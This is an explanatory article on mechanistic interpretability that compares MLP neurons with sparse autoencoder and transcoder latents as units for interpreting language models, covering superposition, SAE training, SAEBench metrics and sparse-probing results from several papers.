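# Comparing neurons and sparse autoencoder latents as units for interpreting language models

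## What neurons and sparse autoencoder latents are

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the model's output from them. Several thousand numbers are too many to understand at once, so researchers split the list into units, look at which texts make each unit active, and write a short label for each one.

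Neurons and sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents are the two main candidate units for interpreting language models. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so using them requires no extra training or approximation. Latents belong to a second network, the SAE, which researchers train afterwards on the model's activations. The SAE reconstructs those activations only roughly, but proponents argue that people can understand latents better than neurons.

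### One token through one layer

A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds. Leaving out some normalisation, a layer updates the stream $r$ in two steps:

$$r' = r + \text{attention}(r, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad r'' = r' + \text{MLP}(r')$$

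Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies $r'$ by a matrix, the up projection, to get a longer vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of that vector individually. The simplest choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A second matrix, the down projection, maps the result back to the length of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream.

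People have used the word "neuron" for a coordinate at three different points on this path.

| Vector | Where it sits | Name for one coordinate | Does a nonlinearity act on each coordinate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP activations | after the nonlinearity, before the down projection | neuron | yes |
| MLP output | after the down projection | MLP output coordinate | no |
| Residual stream | the running sum between layers | residual channel | no |

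*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier circuit research made this mix-up, using MLP outputs as the "neurons" to compare with latents. In the paper's tests, neurons in the strict sense did far better than MLP outputs.

Most recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two linear functions of the input, $g_i$ and $u_i$. Its activation is $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that positive and negative activations correspond to nearly perpendicular input directions, and therefore counts every neuron as two units, one per sign.

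### Why the choice of coordinates matters

ReLU gives the individual coordinates of a layer a role that other directions lack, so rotating the vector just before ReLU changes what the layer computes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if the vector is first rotated by 45° to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a basis with this special role a privileged basis, and generally reserves the word "neuron" for its coordinates. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single coordinates during training, but doesn't guarantee it.

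The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Layers read from it and add to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and build the matching rotation into those matrices. The residual channels would then be completely different, but the model would compute the same function. The same applies to MLP outputs, which go straight into the stream. In theory, then, a residual channel is no more likely to be meaningful than a random direction.

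Trained models depart from this somewhat. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found extreme values in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels of a typical layer in a model with 200 million parameters. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, but the extreme values disappeared from their residual streams. The suspected cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. So the channels are a little special, but apparently as a side effect of training that the model doesn't need.

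### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Even neurons in the strict sense are often hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small model in which one neuron activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit with one meaning monosemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents as a direction in activation space. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others, and reading one overlapping feature also picks up some of the other. If features are rare, they seldom occur together, so the overlap does little harm.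 Elhage and colleagues showed this with a toy network that compressed five features into two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, even though superposition produces them. If two features each have their own neuron and the feature directions are then rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*).

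Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron activates for only one context, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it activates for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron for a reason unrelated to superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, adds that methods like SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The success of SAEs is therefore weak evidence for the superposition theory that motivated them.

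### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a value for each latent:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

The decoder rebuilds the vector from these values. Each latent has a decoder direction $d_i$ of length 1, and

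$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the biases $b_d$ and $b_e$ to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between the two. Papers often call latents "features" too, which obscures the difference between a property the model represents and an entry in a trained dictionary.

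A case with two dimensions and three latents is small enough to do by hand. It uses an arrangement from Shi and colleagues: three features whose directions lie 120° apart,

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose training has found exactly these directions, the encoder uses the same ones, the biases are zero and $\lambda = 0.1$.

Suppose only feature 2 is present, with strength 2. The activation vector is $x = (-1, 1.73)$. Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. Only latent 2 is active, and $2d_2$ reconstructs $x$ perfectly. The loss is $0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The original coordinates separate the features much less cleanly, because feature 2 makes both coordinates nonzero and all three features make the first one nonzero.

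The example also shows why the activity penalty helps find feature directions. Latents that pointed along the axes could also rebuild $x$ perfectly, but they would need activations of 1 and 1.73, for a penalty of 0.27. However, the penalty also leads training to understate the feature slightly, because a bias of −0.05 would give latent 2 the value 1.95 and reduce the loss to 0.1975.

Now suppose feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1. Then $x = (1.5, 0.87)$, and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Latent 1 is 1.5 instead of 2, and latent 2 is 0 even though its feature is present. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), so the reconstruction error term is (0, 0.87) and the loss is $0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90$. If all three features are present with equal strength, their directions cancel, and no decoder of any kind can distinguish this from an input with no features.

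An SAE's width is its number of latents, here 3. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 1 over the two inputs above. Real SAEs are far wider. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

Their error terms are also large enough to affect the model's predictions, whereas a description in terms of all the neurons loses nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), replacing one layer's residual stream in Pythia-70M, a small open model, with the SAE's version raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 25 to 40. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, kept 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and their widest, with 131,072, kept 94.5%.

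*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) studies transcoders, which have the same kind of encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE but take in the MLP's input and learn to predict its output. A transcoder therefore approximates the whole MLP's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single vector.

### The comparisons of 2023

Two papers made the case for latents within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2023. People often cite them together for the claim that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, but the two papers compared rather different things.

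Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream of two Pythia models, and they scored units automatically. GPT-4 wrote a label for each unit from five text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the unit's activations on ten other fragments, half of them highly activating and half random. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Latents scored well above the residual channels, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage. Scores also varied a lot between individual latents. The first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

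That headline comparison was thus with residual channels. Theory gives no reason to expect these channels to be interpretable, and they turned out no more interpretable than random directions. On MLP activations, where neurons have a privileged basis, the paper reports "mixed success". Many latents scored higher than the neurons, but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score.

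Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons in a setting that gave neurons a fair chance. They trained their SAE on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer and compared its 4,096 latents, excluding about 460 that were dead or almost dead, with the layer's 512 neurons. One of the researchers rated a sample of both without knowing which was which, using a rubric that covered the texts that activated each unit and the unit's effect on the next token. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for latents, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Anthropic's model Claude also predicted activations from labels better for latents than for neurons. In a third test, Claude was given only a unit's label and had to judge whether the unit made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58%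 for neurons, where chance was 50%.

For example, one latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone examining the neurons one by one would not notice that the model treats Arabic separately.

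This is good evidence, with two limits. The model had one layer and was very weak, and the result depends on which activations the rater sees. Bricken and colleagues sampled each unit's whole range of activation because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest examples. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since compared neurons with transcoder latents in Gemma 3 4B, a modern open model. Neurons were about as interpretable as the latents on the strongest activations, but clearly less interpretable across the full range. They also found that the two kinds of unit overlap. In the late layers of the models they examined, around half of all latent activity came from latents that closely match a single neuron.

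A unit that is easy to label may not be the best one for detecting a concept, changing a model's behaviour or tracing how the model reached an answer. Researchers have therefore developed other tests, including the benchmark suite SAEBench and the circuit experiments in which neurons caught up with latents. The question is which units are better for each purpose, and by which test.

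## Putting neurons and latents on the same benchmark

To compare units for several purposes, researchers need to run the same set of tests on each kind. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, published such a set for SAEs. Most papers that proposed a better SAE had reported little more than how well it reconstructed activations at a given L0, and it was unclear whether gains on that measure made SAEs more useful. SAEBench has eight metrics in four groups:

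- Reconstruction: loss recovered, or how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.
- Concept detection: sparse probing, or how well a few latents identify a known concept such as the language of a text; and absorption, or how far more specific latents take over cases that a general latent should cover.
- Interpretability: the auto-interp score.
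- Disentanglement: unlearning, or whether forcing some latents to negative values removes knowledge of dangerous biology and nothing else; spurious correlation removal (SCR), or whether ablating a few latents stops a classifier from using gender to guess a profession; targeted probe perturbation (TPP), or whether ablating the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier; and RAVEL, or whether changing latents can move Paris to Japan while its language stays French.

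Karvonen and colleagues also trained over 200 SAEs to run the metrics on. These cover seven architectures, from the original ReLU design to TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* most active latents on each token. The widths are roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and L0 runs from 20 to 1,000. They trained each SAE on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order.

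The paper gives no combined score. Any weighting would be arbitrary, because the metrics differ in scale and noise, and someone who wants readable latents cares about different metrics from someone who wants accurate reconstruction. Whether wider SAEs score better overall would depend on the weights, since going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and auto-interp scores but worsened absorption in every architecture and SCR in most of them. The same problem applies to neurons and latents, so they have to be compared metric by metric.

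### Entering neurons as if they were an SAE

According to its documentation, the *SAE Bench* software package runs on any object with an encoder, a decoder and a few configuration values, so the object doesn't have to be an SAE.

Karvonen and colleagues used this flexibility for their main baseline, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They fitted it on 200 million activations. If the rows of $P$ are these directions and $\mu$ is the average activation, then

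$$\text{encode}(x) = P(x - \mu), \qquad \text{decode}(f) = P^{\top} f + \mu$$

$P$ is square with orthonormal rows, so $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix and the decoder returns $x$ exactly. To benchmark the residual channels instead, one sets $P$ to the identity and $\mu$ to zero, so the encoder and decoder both return their input unchanged. The same settings work for neurons if $x$ is the vector of MLP activations.

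*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different encoder and decoder. The encoder computes the neuron activations from the MLP's input, using the model's own weights, and the decoder is the model's own down projection. This is closer to a transcoder than to an SAE. Each neuron gets a direction in the MLP's output space, where a latent's decoder direction can also lie. In Gemma-2-2B, each layer has 9,216 of these directions in 2,304 dimensions, so they must overlap, as an SAE's do.

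Sparse probing and auto-interp use only the unit values, not the decoder. An SAE with shuffled decoder rows, one of the controls in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), should therefore score the same as the intact SAE on both metrics.

### Loss recovered

Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's average loss when it predicts the next token, $H^*$ the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace them. Then

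$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than deleting the activations scores 0.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists all three losses for SAEs on the MLPs of Gemma-7B. For one SAE at layer 20, the original loss is 2.5426, the loss with the SAE is 2.5682 and the loss with zeros is 2.6881. The score is

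$$\frac{2.5682 - 2.6881}{2.5426 - 2.6881} = \frac{-0.1199}{-0.1455} \approx 0.82$$

For an SAE at layer 27, the original loss is the same, but the loss is 3.7081 with the SAE in place and 26.1114 with the MLP deleted, which gives a score of 0.95. The layer 27 SAE therefore scores higher than the layer 20 SAE, even though it raises the loss by 1.17, about 45 times as much. This happens because deleting the MLP at layer 27 severely damages the model, while deleting the one at layer 20 has little effect. Loss recovered is therefore only comparable between units taken from the same place in the same model.

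### Why the usual plot can't rank neurons

Papers on SAEs usually plot reconstruction quality against L0. One SAE beats another if it reconstructs better at the same L0. A full neuron basis reconstructs activations perfectly, but its L0 is close to 9,216 in Gemma-2-2B because the model's smooth nonlinearity almost never outputs exactly zero. PCA components and residual channels have an L0 of about 2,304. The SAEs in the suite only reach an L0 of around 1,000, so none of them can be compared with these bases at the same L0.

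The opposite corner of the plot is no more informative. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with a single active latent, for instance by having one latent for every possible activation vector.

One can add a curve for neurons to this plot by keeping only the *k* activations with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. L0 is then *k*, and one can measure the reconstruction error as for an SAE. Ye and colleagues kept 10 neurons per token, about 0.1% of the total, at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. These explained 16% of the variance in the MLP's output, which is a lot for so few neurons, but the SAE explained 70%. The comparison isn't like-for-like, though, because the SAE had an L0 near 100.

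Shabalin and Piotrowski found that much of the harm from truncation is easy to repair. In Gemma 3 4B, the uncorrected truncated neurons reconstructed the MLP output worse than a constant guess would, and they also changed the model's predictions a lot, probably because this model applies a normalisation step after the MLP. After a single linear map was trained to correct the truncated output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, but the reconstruction of the MLP output was still clearly worse than the transcoders'. Which method does better here therefore depends on whether the benchmark measures reconstruction or predictions, and predictions seem more relevant for explaining the model's behaviour.

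Truncation also means that a neuron counts as active only when it is among the strongest on that token. In Ye and colleagues' tests, truncation raised auto-interp scores and lowered sparse probing scores. The unlearning test requires some truncation because it first discards every unit that is active on more than a set share of ordinary text (1% or less). Without truncation, this would remove every neuron.

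### What has to match

A comparison should first match the site in the network. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a residual-stream latent at layer 12 may detect French when no neuron in that layer does, because an earlier layer already detected it. A fairer comparison for neurons is an SAE trained on MLP activations, which Bricken and colleagues used, or one trained on MLP outputs, which Ye and colleagues used. The natural comparison for a residual-stream SAE is the residual channels.

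The number of units usually differs too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 neurons in the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, against 425,984 latents in a commonly used set of SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. A neuron with activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$ then becomes two units, with activations $\max(a, 0)$ and $\max(-a, 0)$ and decoder directions $d$ and $-d$. This doubles the number of neuron units to 18,432 per layer, against the SAE's 16,384 latents, without changing the reconstruction or the L0.

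Splitting by sign also avoids an awkward case in the setup of Ye and colleagues, where a neuron can take one of the 10 places with a large negative value, but a unit counts as active only when its value is positive. The neuron would help with reconstruction without providing any text for its label.

Many of the metrics vary strongly with L0, so it needs particular attention. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing methods at several values between 20 and 200, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest keeping about 64 neurons. Ye and colleagues compare 10 neurons with roughly 100 latents, so their truncated neurons are at a disadvantage on reconstruction. The effect of this difference on the other metrics is hard to predict.

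L0 also affects what share of the active units a test covers when it uses a fixed number of them. Sparse probing uses 1, 2 or 5 units, and the main SCR and TPP results come from ablating 20. If 100 latents are active on a token, 20 latents could be a fifth of the active units, while 20 neurons from a full basis are about 0.2%. Using few units makes sense if a person has to inspect each one, but a poor result with 20 neurons doesn't show that the neurons fail to separate the concept.

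Then there is the reconstruction error term. Suppose a test changes the unit values from $f$ to $f'$. If it adds the original error back, the new activation is

$$x' = \text{decode}(f') + \big(x - \text{decode}(f)\big)$$

so the only difference from $x$ comes from the changed units. Karvonen and colleagues do this for SCR and TPP. They leave the error out for RAVEL, where including it often lowered the overall score by about 0.02. The choice makes no difference to a full neuron basis, which has no error. For truncated neurons it matters a great deal, because the error term contains every neuron that the truncation dropped. Adding it back leaves all of those neurons working, so a concept that is spread over many weak neurons survives the ablation. Leaving it out removes them before the test has even begun.

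Nobody can equalise the amount of training that neurons and SAE latents need, and none of the metrics take it into account. Each SAE in the suite needed 500 million tokens of training for a single layer. Neurons need none, which is one of the arguments Arora and colleagues make for using them. Ye and colleagues say that training transcoders for every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model is prohibitively expensive on an academic budget. Truncated neurons with a trained linear map need some training, but less than SAEs.

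### The advantage of searching a larger dictionary

For each concept, sparse probing searches the whole dictionary for the units whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept. A wider dictionary offers more candidates, so its best unit tends to look better even if the units are no better on average.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate if the scores of irrelevant units are independent and follow a normal distribution. The highest of $N$ scores then lies, on average, about where $N$ times the probability of a higher score equals 0.6. For 1,000 units this point is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and for 100,000 it is 4.4. The same calculation gives:

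| Candidates | Example | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,304 | residual channels or PCA components, Gemma-2-2B | 3.5 |
| 9,216 | neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 |
| 16,384 | latents in a medium SAE | 4.0 |
| 65,536 | latents in the widest SAEs of the suite | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | latents in a very wide SAE | 4.9 |

Held-out data remove part of this advantage. SAEBench tests its probes on texts they weren't trained on, so a unit that was selected only through sampling luck scores at chance. But some units that don't represent the concept still correlate with it. A unit for hospital vocabulary, for example, will help to separate nurses from professors in any set of biographies, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain such a unit.

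Suppose irrelevant units have a true accuracy of 55% on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of 2,304 units would reach about 69%, the best of 9,216 about 70% and the best of 65,536 about 72%. Real latents overlap, and some never activate, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than the width.

The effect is real but grows slowly. In this example, the difference between searching 9,216 neurons and 16,384 latents is about half a percentage point, so it can't explain a large gap between neurons and latents. The effect matters more for the PCA baseline. As Karvonen and colleagues (2024) note in the blog post that introduced the benchmark, PCA has a fixed 2,304 components, while SAEs often have many more latents. A simple remedy is to search only a random subset of latents, equal in size to the other basis.

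### Which comparisons exist

Karvonen and colleagues include PCA in all of their charts. They compare SAEs with residual channels on sparse probing and auto-interp, but with neurons only on auto-interp. Ye and colleagues reported most of the missing neuron results, covering every layer of five models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Metric | MLP neurons | Residual channels | PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
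| Loss recovered | no | no | yes |
| Sparse probing | yes | yes | yes |
| Absorption | yes | no | yes |
| Auto-interp | yes | yes | yes |
| Unlearning | no | no | yes |
| SCR | yes | no | yes |
| TPP | yes | no | yes |
| RAVEL | yes | no | yes |

Nobody appears to have published a complete run of the suite on neurons. Ye and colleagues refer to "all eight metrics", but they give no unlearning scores, and for reconstruction they report explained variance instead of loss recovered. Loss recovered is always 1 for a full neuron basis, but it would be informative for a truncated one. Computing time is hardly the obstacle, since a full evaluation takes about two hours per dictionary on a single consumer graphics card, after about three hours of setup, according to the software's documentation.

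On most metrics, neurons and SAEs scored close together, and the differences were typically smaller than the variation between seeds or layers. Even an apparent win can be hard to interpret, as with absorption, where lower is better. At layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the neurons scored 0.000 and the SAE 0.087, with an error margin of 0.173, but an MLP layer with random weights scored 0.007. Absorption arises because a sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for switching off its "starts with S" latent whenever a more specific latent, say for the word "short", is already active. Neurons weren't trained with that penalty, so they are unlikely to show much absorption whether or not they represent first letters well.

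Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with their own SAEs. Their first ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all. The team now thinks the earlier result came from the many latents that never activated.

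## Finding a known concept in a few units

Sparse probing starts from a concept that people have already defined, such as "this text is in French", and measures how well one can detect it from only *k* units. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts with and without the concept. Each task has 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing, cut off after 128 tokens.
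2. Run the model on each text and average every unit's activation over the tokens. This is called mean pooling, and it leaves one number per unit and text.
3. For every unit, subtract its average on the negative training texts from its average on the positive ones. Keep the *k* units with the largest differences, ignoring the sign.
4. Train a logistic regression on those *k* numbers. It learns a weight for each and turns the weighted sum into a probability.
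5. Measure its accuracy on the test texts.

Suppose three units average 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on French texts, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 on other texts. The differences are 0.8, 0.1 and −0.7. With *k* = 1, the probe uses only the first unit. With *k* = 2, it also uses the third, which gets a negative weight because it is more active on other texts.

Step 3 is crude because it ignores how much a unit varies within each class. It ranks a unit that averages 10 on French texts and 8 on others above one that averages 1 and 0, even if the first varies a lot within each class and the second separates the classes perfectly. Rescaling the units can therefore change which ones the probe uses. This may not matter much in practice, since the probing score barely changed when Ye and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by the length of its output direction.

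### The method began with neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, proposed sparse probing to find MLP neurons that respond to a given concept. They looked for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Some concepts seemed to have their own neuron. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. Others respond to French. Ablating one French neuron in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

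Many single neurons could almost perfectly distinguish texts containing a compound word, such as "social security", from texts containing only one of its two words. But when Gurnee and colleagues tested the same neurons on much more text, they found that the neurons were also active on many unrelated phrases. The summed activation of three such neurons is large only for "social security", because each neuron responds to a different set of other phrases.

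A high score at *k* = 1 shows that a unit can separate the texts in the dataset, but not that the unit stands for the concept. A low score at *k* = 1 followed by a high one at *k* = 3 could mean superposition, as with "social security", or that the concept is a combination of simpler ones. For example, a model might detect living female soccer players with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer, each easy to label.

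### SAEs against residual channels and PCA

Gao and colleagues adapted the method to SAEs in 2024, and SAEBench builds on both versions. Its 35 yes-or-no tasks, drawn from five datasets, cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, languages in European Parliament proceedings, programming languages in GitHub files, and topics in news articles.

At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, probing a single residual channel gave an accuracy of 0.65, and every SAE did significantly better. The differences among SAEs were small, whatever their architecture, width or L0. The best scores at *k* = 1 came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, although ReLU SAEs did worse than the other designs on most of the benchmark. Sparse probing is therefore good for distinguishing SAEs from residual channels, but not for ranking SAEs against each other.

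The SAEs' lead over PCA grows substantially as *k* goes from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that take several latents. This fits with feature splitting, in which an SAE has several narrow latents where one might expect a single broad one. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B has one latent for words starting with "L" and another for words starting with "l", and a probe can use both only if *k* is at least 2. Some of the lead may also come from choosing among 65,000 SAE latents instead of 2,304 PCA components.

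In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing and trained SAEs scored 0.72, so the SAEs' lead over residual channels does not establish a lead over random directions.

### Results for MLP neurons

Since residual channels lack a privileged basis, beating them says little about whether latents are better than MLP activations. Ye and colleagues ran the comparison with neurons, using SAEs trained on MLP outputs:

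| Units | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE latents | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.854 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| The 10 most active neurons per token | 0.768 | 0.832 |

The SAEs outperform the full set of neurons by 0.019 and 0.003, but the error margins on these scores are between 0.10 and 0.17, so there is no detectable difference. Truncating to 10 neurons per token hurts performance more than switching from latents to neurons does, which makes sense if a concept often shows up in moderately active neurons.

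Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders instead of SAEs, and neurons did better. They used 113 tasks and measured AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). At *k* = 1, neurons had a higher average AUC than each of the nine transcoders, by 0.03 to 0.07. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, neurons scored 0.872 and the transcoder 0.802, and neurons did better on 87 tasks, worse on 8 and the same on 18. The gap narrowed with more units but didn't close. Some of the gaps are smaller in another set of figures in the same paper, such as 0.011 for Llama 3.1 8B.

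For Gemma 2 2B, the two papers disagree about whether neurons or transcoders do better. The papers differ in their tasks, their transcoders and how they read the activations. Ye and colleagues used one layer at a time and SAEBench's averages over the text. Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the last token, and took the layer with the best test score for each task. A latent that is active on a few French words has a nonzero average over a French text, but may well be zero on the last token. Neurons are almost never exactly zero, so reading a single token may lower their scores less.

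### When the probe finds the wrong unit

Neurons did clearly worse than latents on one kind of concept, two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski built 1,500 tasks from phrases like "public health", with negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, and the best transcoder latent had 0.988. With eight units each, the scores were close, at 0.991 for neurons and 0.996 for latents.

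They then checked what the chosen units respond to. For each phrase, they took the best single unit from the first six layers and found the text that activated it most strongly. This text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents and in none for neurons. The neurons separated the examples well without being specific to the phrase, as Gurnee and colleagues had found with their compound words.

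Transcoder latents can have this problem too. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUCs, but the phrase appeared in the strongest example for 21.7% of the chosen latents in one and 2.6% in the other. Researchers should therefore check a unit's strongest examples as well as its probing score, at least when they want a unit they can label. This check is strict, though, because a neuron may help several others detect "public health" even if its own strongest example is about something else.

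### SAE probes against ordinary probes

A probe doesn't need to be restricted to a few units if the aim is only to detect a concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes that use the model's whole activation vector. They collected the 113 datasets that Shabalin and Piotrowski later reused, which cover properties such as sentiment, grammar and whether a headline made the front page. Most tests use the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

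Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE probes with 16 or 128 latents. Their ordinary probes included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. A researcher could try all of these methods and keep the best, so the comparison does the same. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and reported its AUC on separate test data, first choosing from the ordinary probes alone and then with the SAE probes added. They call this the "quiver of arrows".

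With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The hope was that SAEs would help in harder conditions, because a few meaningful latents should be easier to learn from than thousands of arbitrary coordinates. They didn't:

- With as few as 2 training examples, or with positives making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data, adding SAE probes brought no average improvement.
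- With up to half of the training labels flipped, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression. (The validation labels were wrong too, so here the two methods competed directly.)
- On eight datasets where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, the SAE probe often generalised worse.

One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on its French translation, because the latent isn't active on the French phrase at all.

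The choice of baseline also mattered a lot. When SAE probes used each latent's maximum over the whole text, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens.

What does this say about latents as a basis? Logistic regression on the full vector computes $w \cdot x$, with a penalty on $\lVert w \rVert^2$. If one rotates the activations by a matrix $R$, the weights $Rw$ give exactly the same output at the same penalty:

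$$(Rw) \cdot (Rx) = w \cdot x, \qquad \lVert Rw \rVert^2 = \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The full probe therefore does equally well in every rotated basis. It measures how much information about the concept a linear probe can extract from the layer, whereas a *k*-sparse probe measures how much of that information is in a few units. When a probe on 16 latents does worse than the full probe, some information is missing from those 16. The missing information may be in other latents or in the reconstruction error term, or the latents may represent a slightly different concept.

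These results don't show that neurons would do better. A few neurons also leave out information. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on the same datasets, the AUC of Gemma 2 2B's neurons rose from 0.872 with one neuron to 0.913 with 16. The relevant comparison for choosing between latents and neurons is *k* latents against *k* neurons.

The result is evidence against the more practical claim that latents match human concepts well enough to make them easier to detect when data are scarce or noisy. Kantamneni and colleagues are cautious even about this conclusion, because a basis of the model's "true" features might also help only a little.

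Latents did make some problems in the data easy to notice. One latent distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Running the ordinary probe over a large body of text and checking where it was most active revealed the same problem. In such cases, latents are mainly more convenient, because their labels and examples are already online.

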